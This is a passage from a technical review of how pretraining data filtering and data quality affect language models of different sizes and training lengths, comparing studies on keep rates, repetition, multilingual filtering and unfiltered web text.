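Alongside phi-1, Gunasekar and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter version in the same way, and it solved 45% of HumanEval. *Dr. Boot* lists the CodeGen-Mono models, which were trained on 577 billion tokens, at 12.8% with 350 million parameters and 29.3% with 16.1 billion. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of size, a 1.3-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono would solve roughly 18.5%.

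| Parameters | CodeGen-Mono | phi-1 recipe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 12.8 | 45 | 32 |
| 1.3 billion | 18.5 (estimated) | 50.6 | 32 |

The gain in points is the same at both sizes, so on this measure the recipe didn't matter more for the smaller model. The smaller model gained more as a ratio, 3.5-fold against 2.7-fold, but ratios exaggerate gains from a low starting point. The two families also differ in much more than data, so the comparison shows only that phi-1's success is consistent with a gain that doesn't depend on size.

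Sajith and Kathala (2024), in *Is Training Data Quality or Quantity More Impactful to Small Language Model Performance*, trained a single network of 7.2 million parameters on TinyStories and concluded that quality matters more than quantity. To lower the quality, they replaced some of the stories with copies of one story. When the copies made up the whole dataset, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from about 49% to about 7%, but this is little evidence about the effect of low-quality web text. Cutting the number of stories to a quarter made almost no difference because the runs were too short to use even that many. Each run lasted 1,000 steps of 32 passages with 128 tokens each, or about 4 million tokens, and a quarter of the two million stories contains far more than that. Because the experiment used only one network, it also doesn't test whether data quality matters less for larger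 models.

### When the better text depends on the test

So far "better data" has meant data that raises the scores a builder cares about. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (November 2026), Vaira, Chavales and Nugues show how much which data counts as better depends on the scores chosen. They trained the same networks on equal numbers of words from two sources. One was the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, with articles of about 1,100 words and sentences of 20. The other was the text for BabyLM, a contest in training models on limited data. That text includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles, and its sentences average 7.5 words.

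BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. Entity Tracking describes a series of changes, such as objects moving between boxes, and asks for the final state. Random guessing scores 20% on it. These are the scores of networks with 58 million parameters from one set of runs:

| Words of training text | Source | BLiMP | Entity Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
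| 10 million | *Britannica* | 63.0 | 26.1 |
| 10 million | BabyLM | 69.9 | 23.1 |
| 37 million | *Britannica* | 64.7 | 22.2 |
| 37 million | BabyLM | 74.6 | 16.7 |

Across all models and two sets of runs, models trained on BabyLM text scored higher on BLiMP, a grammar test, in all 20 comparisons, while those trained on *Britannica* scored higher on Entity Tracking in 18 of 20. The grammar result is firmer. BabyLM text breaks into 1.37 times as many tokens for the same number of words, which means more training steps, but the models trained on it kept their advantage when the researchers cut their steps to match.

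Many of the Entity Tracking scores are close to chance, and the 10-million-word comparison in the table reversed in the second set of runs. The gap was much wider, at 37.1 against 14.8, when the small networks also learned from the predictions of larger networks trained on the same text, but only with 10 million words. Vaira and colleagues stress that the *Britannica* advantage doesn't come from factual knowledge. They suspect that long passages on a single topic give practice in keeping track of things, though they haven't tested this.

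The larger networks, with 360 and 705 million parameters, also learned directly from both sources, so this is one of the few experiments to compare the same texts at several model sizes. With 10 million words, BabyLM's lead on BLiMP, averaged over the two sets of runs, was 7.9 points at 58 million parameters, 8.1 at 360 million and 8.0 at 705 million. With 37 million words, it was 9.8, 8.8 and 9.9. The choice of text made a large difference, which was about the same at every size. These results don't test the storage argument, because with 10 million words even the smallest network had about three parameters or more per token, so every network had enough capacity to store the text.

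## How the benefit of filtering and the best strictness change with model size

The choice between *Britannica* and the BabyLM text mattered about equally at three model sizes, but neither is a filtered web crawl. Several teams have tested web filters on models of different sizes. Some looked for the best keep rate at each size, and others measured how much each model gained from the same filter.

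### The best keep rate at each level of compute

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports the broadest search for the best share of the data to keep. The team used BETR, its method of ranking pages by similarity to benchmark questions, to filter Nemotron-CC, a pool of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them in pages that a language model rewrote. They kept the top 3%, 10% or 30% of tokens, or the whole pool, and trained 53 models on each version. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens.

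To compare the four versions at any compute budget, the team fitted the usual formula for predicting loss from model size and training tokens, separately for each benchmark. It then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy. Together, the two fits predict the score of a compute-optimal model at a given budget. The team repeated the fitting on thousands of random resamples of its models and counted how often each keep rate scored best.

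Below 10²¹ FLOPs, the 3% version was most likely to be best. Around 10²² it was the 10% version, and beyond 10²³ the 30% version. The team summarised this as

best keep rate (%) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOPs. With an exponent of a quarter, the best keep rate doubles for every 16-fold increase in compute. On a second pool, a lightly cleaned crawl of 24 trillion tokens, the fit was 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14, which takes about 140 times more compute to double.

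The next table shows the results of both formulas. The model sizes assume 11 tokens per parameter, because the team found that 10 to 12 was compute-optimal for its models, fewer than the usual 20.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Compute-optimal size (parameters) | Best keep rate, Nemotron-CC | Best keep rate, second pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 billion | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 10²¹ | 3.9 billion | 7.1% | 5.2% |
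| 10²² | 12 billion | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| 10²³ | 39 billion | 22.5% | 10.0% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. The team tested only four keep rates. At 10²³ FLOPs the formula gives 22.5%, while the best tested rate was 30%, and nobody trained a model at 20% to see which is closer. Rounding the exponent to two decimals could by itself change a prediction by about a quarter. The formula also fails above about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, where it gives a keep rate over 100%. The team acknowledges that another kind of curve might fit better near that limit.

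The largest run in the grid used 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the shift to 30% is an extrapolation to about 17 times more compute and a network six times larger than any the team trained. The shift from 3% to 10% starts within the range of the experiments, so it is better supported.

The best keep rates for the two pools are close at 10²⁰ FLOPs but differ by more than a factor of two at 10²³. One reason may be that, in Nemotron-CC, a model rewrote the best pages in five styles and the worst pages only once. This raised the share of good text, so a looser filter lets in less bad text. If that's right, a builder can't rely on the best keep rate from someone else's pool, because the top 10% of one pool may be worse than the top 30% of another.

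### Model size or training length

Larger models in this study also trained on more tokens, so the rise in the best keep rate could come from either. To separate them, the team fixed the size at 6.6 billion parameters and varied only the number of training tokens, D. The best keep rate still moved from 3% to 10%, but more slowly, and it didn't reach 30% at any budget below 10²⁴ FLOPs. The fit was

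best keep rate (%) ≈ 0.26 × D^0.13

At 10²³ FLOPs, a 6.6-billion-parameter model would train on about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 10.6%. The compute-optimal formula gives 22.5% for the same compute, which suggests that model size matters as well as compute.

A rough calculation suggests that ten times as many parameters would raise the best keep rate 2.3-fold, while ten times as many tokens would raise it 1.35-fold. It assumes that the best keep rate is proportional to N^a × D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Along the compute-optimal line, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so the exponent for compute is (a + b)/2. That has to equal 0.25, and the fixed-size fit gives b = 0.13, so a = 0.37.

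This is the best evidence for the view that smaller models need stricter filters because they are small, but it is still shaky. The calculation assumes that the exponent of 0.13, which the team measured at only one size, holds at other sizes. The two formulas also disagree where they should give the same result. A 6.6-billion-parameter model is compute-optimal at about 73 billion tokens, for which one formula gives 9% and the other 7%.

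The difference matters most for small models that train for a long time. Training SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. For that much compute, the first formula gives a keep rate of 23%, but treating model size and training length separately gives about 8%. If the separate exponents are right, a builder who set SmolLM2's filter from compute alone would keep about three times as much text as they should.

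The same runs also bear on the claim that junk uses up a network's storage capacity. If it did, the best network for unfiltered text should be larger, with fewer tokens per parameter, than the best network for filtered text. The team found that the best number of tokens per parameter was about the same for every selection method, including no filter, within the uncertainty of the fits, and showed no significant trend with compute. However, these networks were trained on only 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, and capacity might start to matter in longer runs.

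### When the good text runs out

All of this assumes that the filtered text never runs out. Even the 3% version of Nemotron-CC has about 190 billion tokens, more than the longest run in the grid uses. But keeping 8% of the pool would leave about 500 billion tokens, and SmolLM2's 11-trillion-token training run would repeat them about 22 times.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) had already studied that situation in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions from noisy pairs collected on the web. One common filter scores each pair with an already trained CLIP model and drops any pair whose similarity is below 0.28. Another, T-MARS, hides any writing in the picture and then drops half of the pairs. Developers usually choose such a filter without considering how long they will train. Goyal and colleagues argue that they must consider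 it, because the ranking of the filtered datasets changes with the amount of training.

The cause is repetition. With a small compute budget, a model sees the best pairs once or a few times and learns a lot from each. With a large budget, it sees the same pairs many times and learns less each time, until fresh pairs of lower quality are more useful. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) models this as a quality that falls exponentially with the number of epochs.

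Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict filter keeps a tenth of a pool. The filtered text starts with a quality of 1 and the whole pool with 0.5, and the quality of each falls by a factor of e with every five passes the model makes through it. The filtered text is better until the model has gone through it almost four times, which is the same number of tokens as 0.4 passes through the pool, and after that the whole pool is better. In this example the crossover depends on how long the model trains and not on its size, so a small model with a long enough run would reach it too.

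The BETR team notes that larger CLIP models did best with looser filters only when data was repeated, while its own language models showed a similar pattern before any repetition. So there are two separate reasons to loosen a filter, one that depends on how many times the model would go through the filtered text and another that seems to depend on the model's size.

### A test that found no trend

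Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same pattern and didn't find it. They trained models of several sizes and training lengths on the top-scoring text from a classifier, with several sets of good examples, and looked for the best keep rate at each level of compute. Although their appendix is headed "Optimal thresholds vary with compute", they report no clear trend after accounting for noise. They think the BETR team's reliance on extrapolation probably explains the disagreement.

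That criticism is fair for the 30% figure but less so for the shift from 3% to 10%. The test by Nait Saada and colleagues also had little chance of detecting a trend. The models they list have 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 8 to 120 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Over that range, the BETR formula gives a best keep rate of 2% to 7%, and 3% was the best of the four rates tested for BETR almost throughout, so both results can be right. The methods also differ, since Nait Saada and colleagues filtered towards general sets of good text, while BETR aims directly at the benchmarks.

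Their experiment with shuffled words suggests that the benefit of filtering depends more on training length than on model size. With models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, training on cleaner text gave a lower loss on the dirtier text in mostly the same cases at every size, but in fewer cases as the number of training tokens grew.

### The gain from one filter

A builder who has already chosen a filter will want to know how much it helps at a given size. Training length has to come first, because it changes the answer even when the size doesn't. The BETR team trained 6.7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens and on 1.4 trillion, with the same 10% filter. These are the average scores on the ten benchmarks that the filter targeted:

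| Pool | Training tokens | No quality filter | Top 10% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pool | 140 billion | 56.0 | 62.3 | 6.3 |
| Second pool | 1.4 trillion | 63.3 | 66.5 | 3.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | 140 billion | 59.5 | 64.6 | 5.1 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.4 trillion | 64.9 | 67.5 | 2.6 |

Ten times as much training halved the gain from filtering on both pools. Repeated data doesn't explain this, because a tenth of the second pool is 2.4 trillion tokens, more than the longer run used. The gain shrank because the unfiltered model partly caught up after seeing ten times as much useful text. Comparisons in which the larger model also trains longer will therefore tend to show that filtering matters less for larger models, even if size has no effect.

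In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) found the opposite of what the phi-3 argument implies. They took two models that had seen very little Portuguese, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion), and continued training them on Portuguese web text. One version of each model trained on 100 billion tokens without a quality filter. The other made two passes over a subset of about 10 billion tokens that a classifier had scored as educational or scientific. They tested the models on PoETa V2, a set of more than 40 Portuguese tasks with scores normalised to one scale.

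| Continued training | 7 billion parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text, 100 billion tokens | 34.6 | 14.4 |
| Unfiltered text, 20 billion tokens | 32.9 | 13.0 |
| Educational subset, 20 billion tokens | 37.6 | 13.7 |

Filtering raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 3.0 points and lowered the 1.1-billion-parameter model's by 0.7, compared with unfiltered models trained on 100 billion tokens. Those unfiltered models had five times as much training as the filtered ones. With equal tokens, filtering helped at both sizes, by 4.7 points for the larger model and 0.7 for the smaller. In that comparison, the larger model gained in every task category, but the smaller one lost 3.6 points on maths and 3.7 on code, and gained 4.9 on social media tasks.

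Almeida and colleagues conclude that larger models are better able to exploit curated text, and that small ones may lack the capacity to benefit from it and need more diverse data. Phi-3's developers use limited capacity to argue the reverse. Limited capacity can evidently be used to explain either result, which is a reason not to put much weight on it here.

The experiment is also weak evidence about size, because the two models differ in more than their number of parameters. Before the Portuguese training, Llama 2 scored 29.2 on the tasks and TinyLlama 10.1. TinyLlama was near the bottom of the scale in several categories and below zero on exam questions. Its fall in maths from 4.4 to 0.7 may reflect guessing more than the filter's effect. A filter may well do little for a model that can't yet do the tasks.

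The paper's figures are inconsistent too. Its text reports final scores of 36.3 for the large filtered model and 14.6 and 14.1 for the small models, but its table lists 37.57, 14.4 and 13.7. It also says that Portuguese made up 0.05% of Llama 2's training text, "approximately 10 billion tokens", but 0.05% of 2 trillion tokens is 1 billion. These inconsistencies don't reverse the direction of the results, but the 0.7-point difference between the small models is hardly larger than the discrepancies in the scores.

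### Similar gains in French and German

Two other studies avoided the problem of different starting points by training models of different sizes from scratch. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) filtered French text without a set of good French examples. They trained a classifier on good and ordinary English pages, using an embedding model that works across more than 50 languages, so the classifier could score French pages directly. They kept the top 10% of a French web pool and trained models of 350 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text.

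On six science and common-sense tests translated into French, filtering raised scores by about 2 points for the models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and by about 1 point for the model with 2.7 billion. This fits the claim that data quality matters more for small models, but Seto and colleagues give another explanation. There was too little filtered text for the largest model, which trained on it for twice as many passes as the others. They expect more filtered text would have helped it more. The largest model also trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

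They also trained models on English and French together, filtering only the French half. Filtering raised French scores by 1.2 points at both 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. English scores didn't change at the smaller size and fell by 0.6 points at the larger one.

The French experiments also show that filtering a limited pool too strictly can reduce the gain. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with no filter, 50.4 with the top 10% of the pool and 49.3 with the top 5%. Seto and colleagues attribute the drop from 50.4 to 49.3 to repetition, since the smaller dataset was used for the same number of training steps. The model trained on the top 10% reached the unfiltered model's final score in a fifth of the steps, a compute multiplier of about 5.

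In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) tested how far a builder can push repetition. German has far less web text than English, so a strict filter soon forces a model to train on the same pages repeatedly. They scored 496 million German documents for coherence, information value and educational quality. The 5% that passed all three filters, about 28 billion tokens, formed the Dense-Core set. They compared models trained on Dense-Core for 100 billion tokens, about 3.6 epochs, with models trained once on 100 billion randomly sampled tokens.

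In experiments by Aynetdinov and colleagues, filtering raised the average score on six German benchmarks by 4.89 points for a model with 350 million parameters and by 5.14 for one with 1 billion. Tripling the size of the model trained on random text raised its score by only about 2.5 points. The 0.25-point difference between the two gains from filtering is too small to interpret, although the researchers describe the gap as slightly wider at the larger size. When the BETR team trained ten copies of one model from different random starting points, the average score on its ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.24. Comparing two gains involves four models, so by that measure the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

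After instruction tuning, three language models graded the tuned models' answers to 1,000 prompts. Filtering raised the share of correct answers from 9.1% to 14.4% at 350 million parameters, and from 18.0% to 24.0% at 1 billion. The larger model gained slightly more percentage points, but the smaller one gained more as a ratio, 1.6-fold against 1.3-fold. These results could therefore support the claim that quality matters more for small models or for large ones, depending on the measure.

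Dense-Core still led at 350 million parameters after 200 billion tokens, or seven epochs, although earlier work had concluded that returns diminish after about four. Doubling the training from 100 to 200 billion tokens added 2.1 points at 1 billion parameters and 0.9 at 350 million, so larger models seem to gain more from repeated training on good text. Builders of small models therefore have reason to be more careful about repetition. This is a drawback of the strictest filters, which leave less text and so require more repetition.

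Repeating filtered data also helps only if the filter is good. When Aynetdinov and colleagues trained a model on another team's filtered German set of 21 billion tokens, it scored 33.1, less than the 34.4 from random text. Their design slightly favours the filtered sets because each dataset had its own tokeniser. On shared test text, the Dense-Core tokeniser needed about 5% fewer tokens per word, so the Dense-Core model was trained on a little more text for the same number of tokens. This applied at both model sizes, so it shouldn't affect the comparison between them.

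### Removing a whole subject

What a model loses through filtering can also depend on its size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted to stop models learning a dangerous subject without harming their other learning. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu with the medical text removed.

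They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. To remove tokens, a classifier marks each medical token, which is then either kept in the input but left out of the training loss, or replaced with a placeholder. Most pages that mention medicine also contain other material, so token filtering can remove the same amount of medical text and keep more of the rest. In 521-million-parameter models, token filtering raised the loss on biology papers less than document filtering did, for the same increase in loss on medical papers.

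Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more compute a model trained on the filtered text needs to perform as well on medical papers as one trained on the unfiltered text. The slowdown grew with model size. For their 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was about 30-fold when they removed documents and 7,000-fold when they removed tokens.

The 7,000-fold figure seems to come from extending the trend of the unfiltered models below the sizes tested. The models were compute-optimal, so compute grows as the square of size, and the largest used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would have only about 20 million parameters, a third the size of the smallest model trained. The smaller slowdown from document filtering is within the tested range.

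This experiment filtered out useful medical pages instead of poor ones, and larger models lost more from it. Unfiltered models learned more medicine as they grew, while filtered models improved much more slowly. A small model would have learned little medicine from those pages anyway. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary quality filter, which also discards some useful material. Larger models lose more without that material, which would be one reason for the best keep rate to rise with size.

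The experiment is also relevant to displacement. Filtering out the medical text removed a great many facts, but Rathi and Radford report no resulting gain in other subjects. They found no noticeable drop on MMLU questions about biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects, and a slightly higher loss on biology papers. The models had trained on few tokens per parameter, so they probably had spare capacity.

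### A scaling law with a quality term

Subramanyam and colleagues tried to put data quality into the formula that relates loss to size and training tokens. They add a number Q, between 0 and 1, for the usable share of the information in a dataset:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

When Q = 1, this is the usual formula, where E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are. Poor data quality increases only the third term, which is the loss from having too little text.

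The justification is an effective sample size. If some of the text is corrupted, a model learns as much from D tokens as it would from a smaller number of clean ones, D × Q^g. For measurements with added random noise, Q is the ratio of the ordinary noise to the actual noise, and statistics gives g = 1. For labels that are randomly flipped with probability η, the effective share of the data is (1 − 2η)². Subramanyam and colleagues set Q = 1 − η and say that g is then about 2, which looks like a mistake. With 10% of labels flipped, the effective share is 0.64, but 0.9² is 0.81. The exponent would have to be about 4 to come close to 0.64.

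They offer two ways to estimate Q. The first is 1 minus the share of corrupted tokens. The second is e^(−Δ), where Δ measures how deficient the dataset is. They require Δ to add up when two independent datasets are merged, so merging two datasets of quality 0.8 would give one of quality 0.64, worse than either. This makes the first estimate easier to defend. They tested the law on translation data and on C4, with three amounts of text and seven levels of deliberately added noise, and the loss followed it predictably.

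The allocation of quality to the third term has a simple implication. For two datasets of quality Q₁ and Q₂, with Q₁ the cleaner, the difference in loss at the same size and training length is

(B/D^β) × (1/Q₂^γ − 1/Q₁^γ)

The number of parameters cancels out, so according to this law, cleaner text lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models trained on the same number of tokens. The gain shrinks as training gets longer. With the Chinchilla paper's value of β = 0.28, training on ten times as many tokens divides the gain by 1.9.

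This describes the training-steps version of the claim in mathematical form, and it can be set against the other experiments:

| Study | Models | Text | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters | English web, two pools | Best keep rate rises with compute, more slowly at a fixed size; at 6.7 billion, ten times the training halves the gain |
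| *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* | CLIP image-text models | Image-caption pairs from the web | Best filter depends on compute, because good data repeats |
| Nait Saada and colleagues | 125 million to 1.3 billion | Multilingual web | No clear trend in the best keep rate |
| Almeida and colleagues | 1.1 and 7 billion, different base models | Portuguese web, continued training | Gain of 0.7 points at 1.1 billion and 4.7 at 7 billion for equal tokens; −0.7 and 3.0 against five times more unfiltered text |
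| Seto and colleagues | 350 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion | French web | Gains of about 2, 2 and 1 points, with more repetition at the largest size |
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | 350 million and 1 billion | German web | Gains of 4.9 and 5.1 points |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | English educational web, medicine removed | Larger models fall further behind on the removed subject |
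| Subramanyam and colleagues | A formula for any size | Translation data and C4, with added noise | Quality affects the data term, so the gain in loss is the same at every size |

As the law implies, the German gains are nearly equal across model sizes when training length is the same, and so are the French gains at the two smaller sizes. At a fixed model size, the BETR team's gains fell by a factor of 1.9 to 2.0 when training became ten times longer, almost exactly the factor the formula gives. Some of that agreement is luck, because the formula applies to loss and those gains are in benchmark points. The Portuguese results don't fit, and neither would results from any experiment in which the small model is too weak to show an improvement.

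The law can't explain a best keep rate that rises before the text repeats. If a stricter filter always gives a higher Q, the strictest filter is best at every model size and training length. The best filter can change only if the datasets also differ in some other term, which the BETR team allowed for by fitting all five constants separately for each dataset. In an invented example, strictly filtered text has B = 300 and a floor E of 2.05, measured on the benchmarks, while loosely filtered text has B = 410 and a floor of 2.00. The strict text has the higher floor because it leaves out some subjects altogether. With β = 0.28, the strict text gives the lower loss up to about 870 billion tokens, and the loose text does after that.

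In that case the crossover still doesn't depend on size. It does if the size term differs too, so that a larger network gains more from the loose text than a small one. The rough exponents from the BETR fits, 0.37 for parameters and 0.13 for tokens, suggest that the crossover does depend on size. *Why Larger Models Learn More* provides a plausible mechanism. The extra pages in a loosely filtered dataset cover rarer material, which a narrow network forgets between one appearance and the next, while a wide one retains some of it. On this account, a small model needs a stricter filter because it can't use the pages that a looser filter would add, whether or not those pages harm it.

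## Large networks trained on unfiltered text

If small networks need strict filters because they can't use the pages that a looser filter would add, a large enough network should be able to use all of them. Mohri and colleagues concluded in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026) that "with enough compute, the best data filter is no data filter". The title refers to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. They take its lesson to be that hand-designed methods do well at small scale but eventually do worse than simple ones that make better use of extra compute.

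The largest models are running out of filtered text. The compute-optimal rule of thumb gives 20 trillion training tokens for a network with a trillion parameters, but the filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline has only 3.8 trillion. Phi-3-mini, a small model, was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, all of which could have come from DCLM-Baseline without repeating a page.

### Six versions of a small sample

Mohri and colleagues compared their smallest Common Crawl sample, about 670 million tokens of pages saved before 2023, with five filtered versions of it. The filtered versions ranged from about 338 million tokens (the stop-word filter) to 14 million (DCLM-Baseline).

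They trained networks of several sizes on all six versions. For each size and dataset, they kept doubling the length of training, starting a new run from scratch each time. They also tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes a network less likely to memorise repeated text. The study used more than 20,000 GPU hours.

The score is the average loss on three text collections: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and the synthetic Cosmopedia. All three are fairly clean English, unlike most of the sample, so any bias in the test should favour the filtered versions.

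The unfiltered sample gave the worst loss of the six versions with little compute but the best with the most compute. Its lowest loss was 3.37, from the 1-billion-parameter network, and larger networks would probably have lowered it further. This loss is still poor, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about one in 29, because the network saw so little distinct text.

With enough training, networks with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. The 15-million-parameter network was still improving after 100 billion tokens, about 150 passes over the sample, but its results on unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with its results on text from any of the five filters except DCLM-Baseline.

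The first comparison was not a fair test of DCLM-Baseline, because the filter had left only 14 million tokens. At the batch size used, a network gets through those in 27 training steps, and a large network soon memorises them. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, about seven times as many. The unfiltered sample and the looser filters still gave better results, given a large enough network and enough training. Scores on three benchmarks, PIQA, ARC-Easy and SocialIQA (questions about social situations), were much noisier but followed roughly the same trends.

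### Where the curves cross

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) describes how a fixed amount of text limits what a network can learn from repeated training in general. As compute grows, the best run uses a larger network and more epochs, until the loss stops improving at some finite amount of compute. Larger networks also reach their lowest loss after fewer epochs.

As in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, the curves cross because the network runs out of things to learn from the filtered text while it can still learn from the lower-quality pages. Larger networks reach that point sooner, so their curves cross earlier.

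To see whether the result depends on the small sample, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, this time only against the RefinedWeb rules. These are some of the results, in order of how many tokens the unfiltered sample has for each parameter:

| Network | Unfiltered sample | Sample tokens per parameter | Does unfiltered text win? |
|---|---|---|---|
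| 1 billion | 670 million | 0.7 | Yes, after about 1 epoch |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 | Yes, after about 3 epochs |
| 80 million | 670 million | 8 | Yes |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 10 | Yes, after about 10 epochs |
| 15 million | 670 million | 45 | No sign of it after about 150 epochs |
| 80 million | 10 billion | 125 | No |

With a sample 15 times larger, the 1-billion-parameter network needed about 150 times as much training before unfiltered text gave better results, roughly 100 billion tokens instead of 670 million. Larger samples take more epochs to reach this crossing point. Beyond about 100 epochs the loss sometimes starts to rise again, so the curves may never cross, as seems to happen with the 80-million-parameter network on the largest sample.

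In these experiments, a network is "large" relative to its pool. One with 330 million parameters counts as large because its pool has only two tokens per parameter. Judging by the table, the limit lies between 10 and 45 tokens per parameter, though six cases and one filter aren't enough to locate it precisely. Some of the crossing points are also extrapolations, for which the researchers extended a falling loss curve instead of finishing the run.

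### Random strings and shuffled pages

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together in random order. For the second, they took real web pages from outside the sample and shuffled their words. In the most extreme case, they added eight times as much shuffled text as the sample contained, so only about a tenth of the tokens came from intact pages.

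The networks did far better than random guessing even when trained on the worst of these datasets. The 15-million-parameter network did worse with any amount of either kind of junk, but the gap closed as the networks grew.

At 330 million parameters, every dataset with shuffled pages overtook the clean sample after about 11 billion training tokens, except the one with eight times as much shuffled text. The researchers stopped that run at 100 billion tokens but expect it would eventually have overtaken the clean sample too. They think the benefit comes from which words appear together, since a shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still has "France" and "Paris" in the same passage.

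The scarcity of clean text probably explains much of this. After 11 billion tokens, a network trained only on the clean sample has processed each page about 16 times. A network trained on a sample with twice as much shuffled text as clean text has processed each page between five and six times, along with many words from pages that the clean sample doesn't include. New text can evidently be more useful, even when shuffled, than a sixteenth pass over an intact page. Developers who still have unused intact pages have no reason to add shuffled ones.

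The shuffled text did have one lasting drawback, which appears at the very start of a document. There is no earlier text there to show whether the words are in order, so the network's predictions have to allow for both possibilities. For the 330-million-parameter network trained with twice as much shuffled text as clean text, the advantage over training on the clean sample disappeared on the first token. Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger networks to fix this, but it matters little in ordinary use.

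Random strings had a smaller effect in either direction, and adding 20% of them even lowered the loss slightly. They probably do so little harm because a network can recognise them almost at once and needs few parameters to learn the rest. Storing the 10,000 invented words takes about 28 bits each, or some 140,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, which is about 1% of the smallest network. Once the network has stored them, its best prediction is an even guess among them.

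Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025, *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*) trained networks of the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 124 million parameters, on data in which random tokens replaced up to 20% of the real text. The loss on clean text from the same source rose by only about 1%. On scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, the networks trained with noise had a lower loss than those trained without it. Noise may make a network less likely to fit its training text too closely.

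These effects look much milder than the 20-fold loss that junk biographies caused, but the network could not tell those biographies from the useful ones until it had learned the names. Gibberish is easy to recognise, and much real web junk, such as menus, spam and text in the wrong language, should be closer to gibberish than to junk biographies.

### A network with room for one task

Mohri and colleagues explain these results with a very simple network. It has one hidden layer, computes no nonlinear functions, and predicts a list of numbers from another list. Its size is its rank r, the number of values that it can pass from its input to its output. The data come from several tasks, and the tasks have separate inputs, so the network can always tell which one it is dealing with. With unlimited data, the lowest average squared error is

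error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

Each σ² value measures how much error results if the network leaves out one pattern in the data. A network of rank r keeps the r patterns with the largest values and loses the rest. When the tasks also have separate outputs, each σ² is the task's frequency times its strength, which is the average squared size of its correct answers. This gives the same kind of ranking as in *Why Larger Models Learn More*.

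Suppose there are two tasks of strength 1, a useful one that makes up 1/8 of the data and a junk one that makes up the other 7/8. In the useful task, the network should copy a random number x₁ to its first output. In the junk task, it should copy a random number x₂ to its second output. Leaving out the useful task adds 1/8 to the loss, and leaving out the junk task adds 7/8.

A network of rank 1 can pass on only one value. Its average error is lowest if it passes on x₂, so it learns the junk perfectly and the useful task not at all. On the useful task it is as bad as a network that always answers zero. Splitting the difference doesn't help. If the network passes on a blend that gives weight sin²θ to x₂ and cos²θ to x₁, its error is

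error = (1/8) × sin²θ + (7/8) × cos²θ

which is lowest when the blend is all x₂. More training on the same mixture changes nothing, because this is already the best that the network can do.

If a filter removes all the junk, the same rank-1 network learns the useful task perfectly. An imperfect filter also works if it removes more than six-sevenths of the junk, because the remaining junk is then rarer than the useful text. Removing half of the junk doesn't help this network, because the junk task still appears three and a half times as often as the useful one. Real networks learn many tasks, each of them partially, so they shouldn't have such a sharp threshold.

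A rank-2 network learns both tasks from unfiltered data. Its error on the useful task is zero with or without the junk.

The model explains well why the 15-million-parameter network fails however long it trains, and why filtering stops mattering for large networks. It doesn't explain why filtering would hurt them, because the rank-2 network performs equally well on filtered and unfiltered data. The gain from unfiltered data must come from things the model omits, mainly that real data are limited and that the "junk" pages contain some useful text.

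It also leaves out time. A rank-1 network could never recover through longer training, as the networks in the junk biography experiment largely did.

### How much compute the whole crawl would take

The full crawl that Mohri and colleagues sampled from has 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times more than their largest sample. To estimate when it would beat its RefinedWeb version, they measured, for each network size and sample size, the smallest number of training tokens at which unfiltered text gives a lower loss than the same network ever reaches on RefinedWeb text. They then needed to choose a path along which the network, the sample and the training length grow together, and they tried two:

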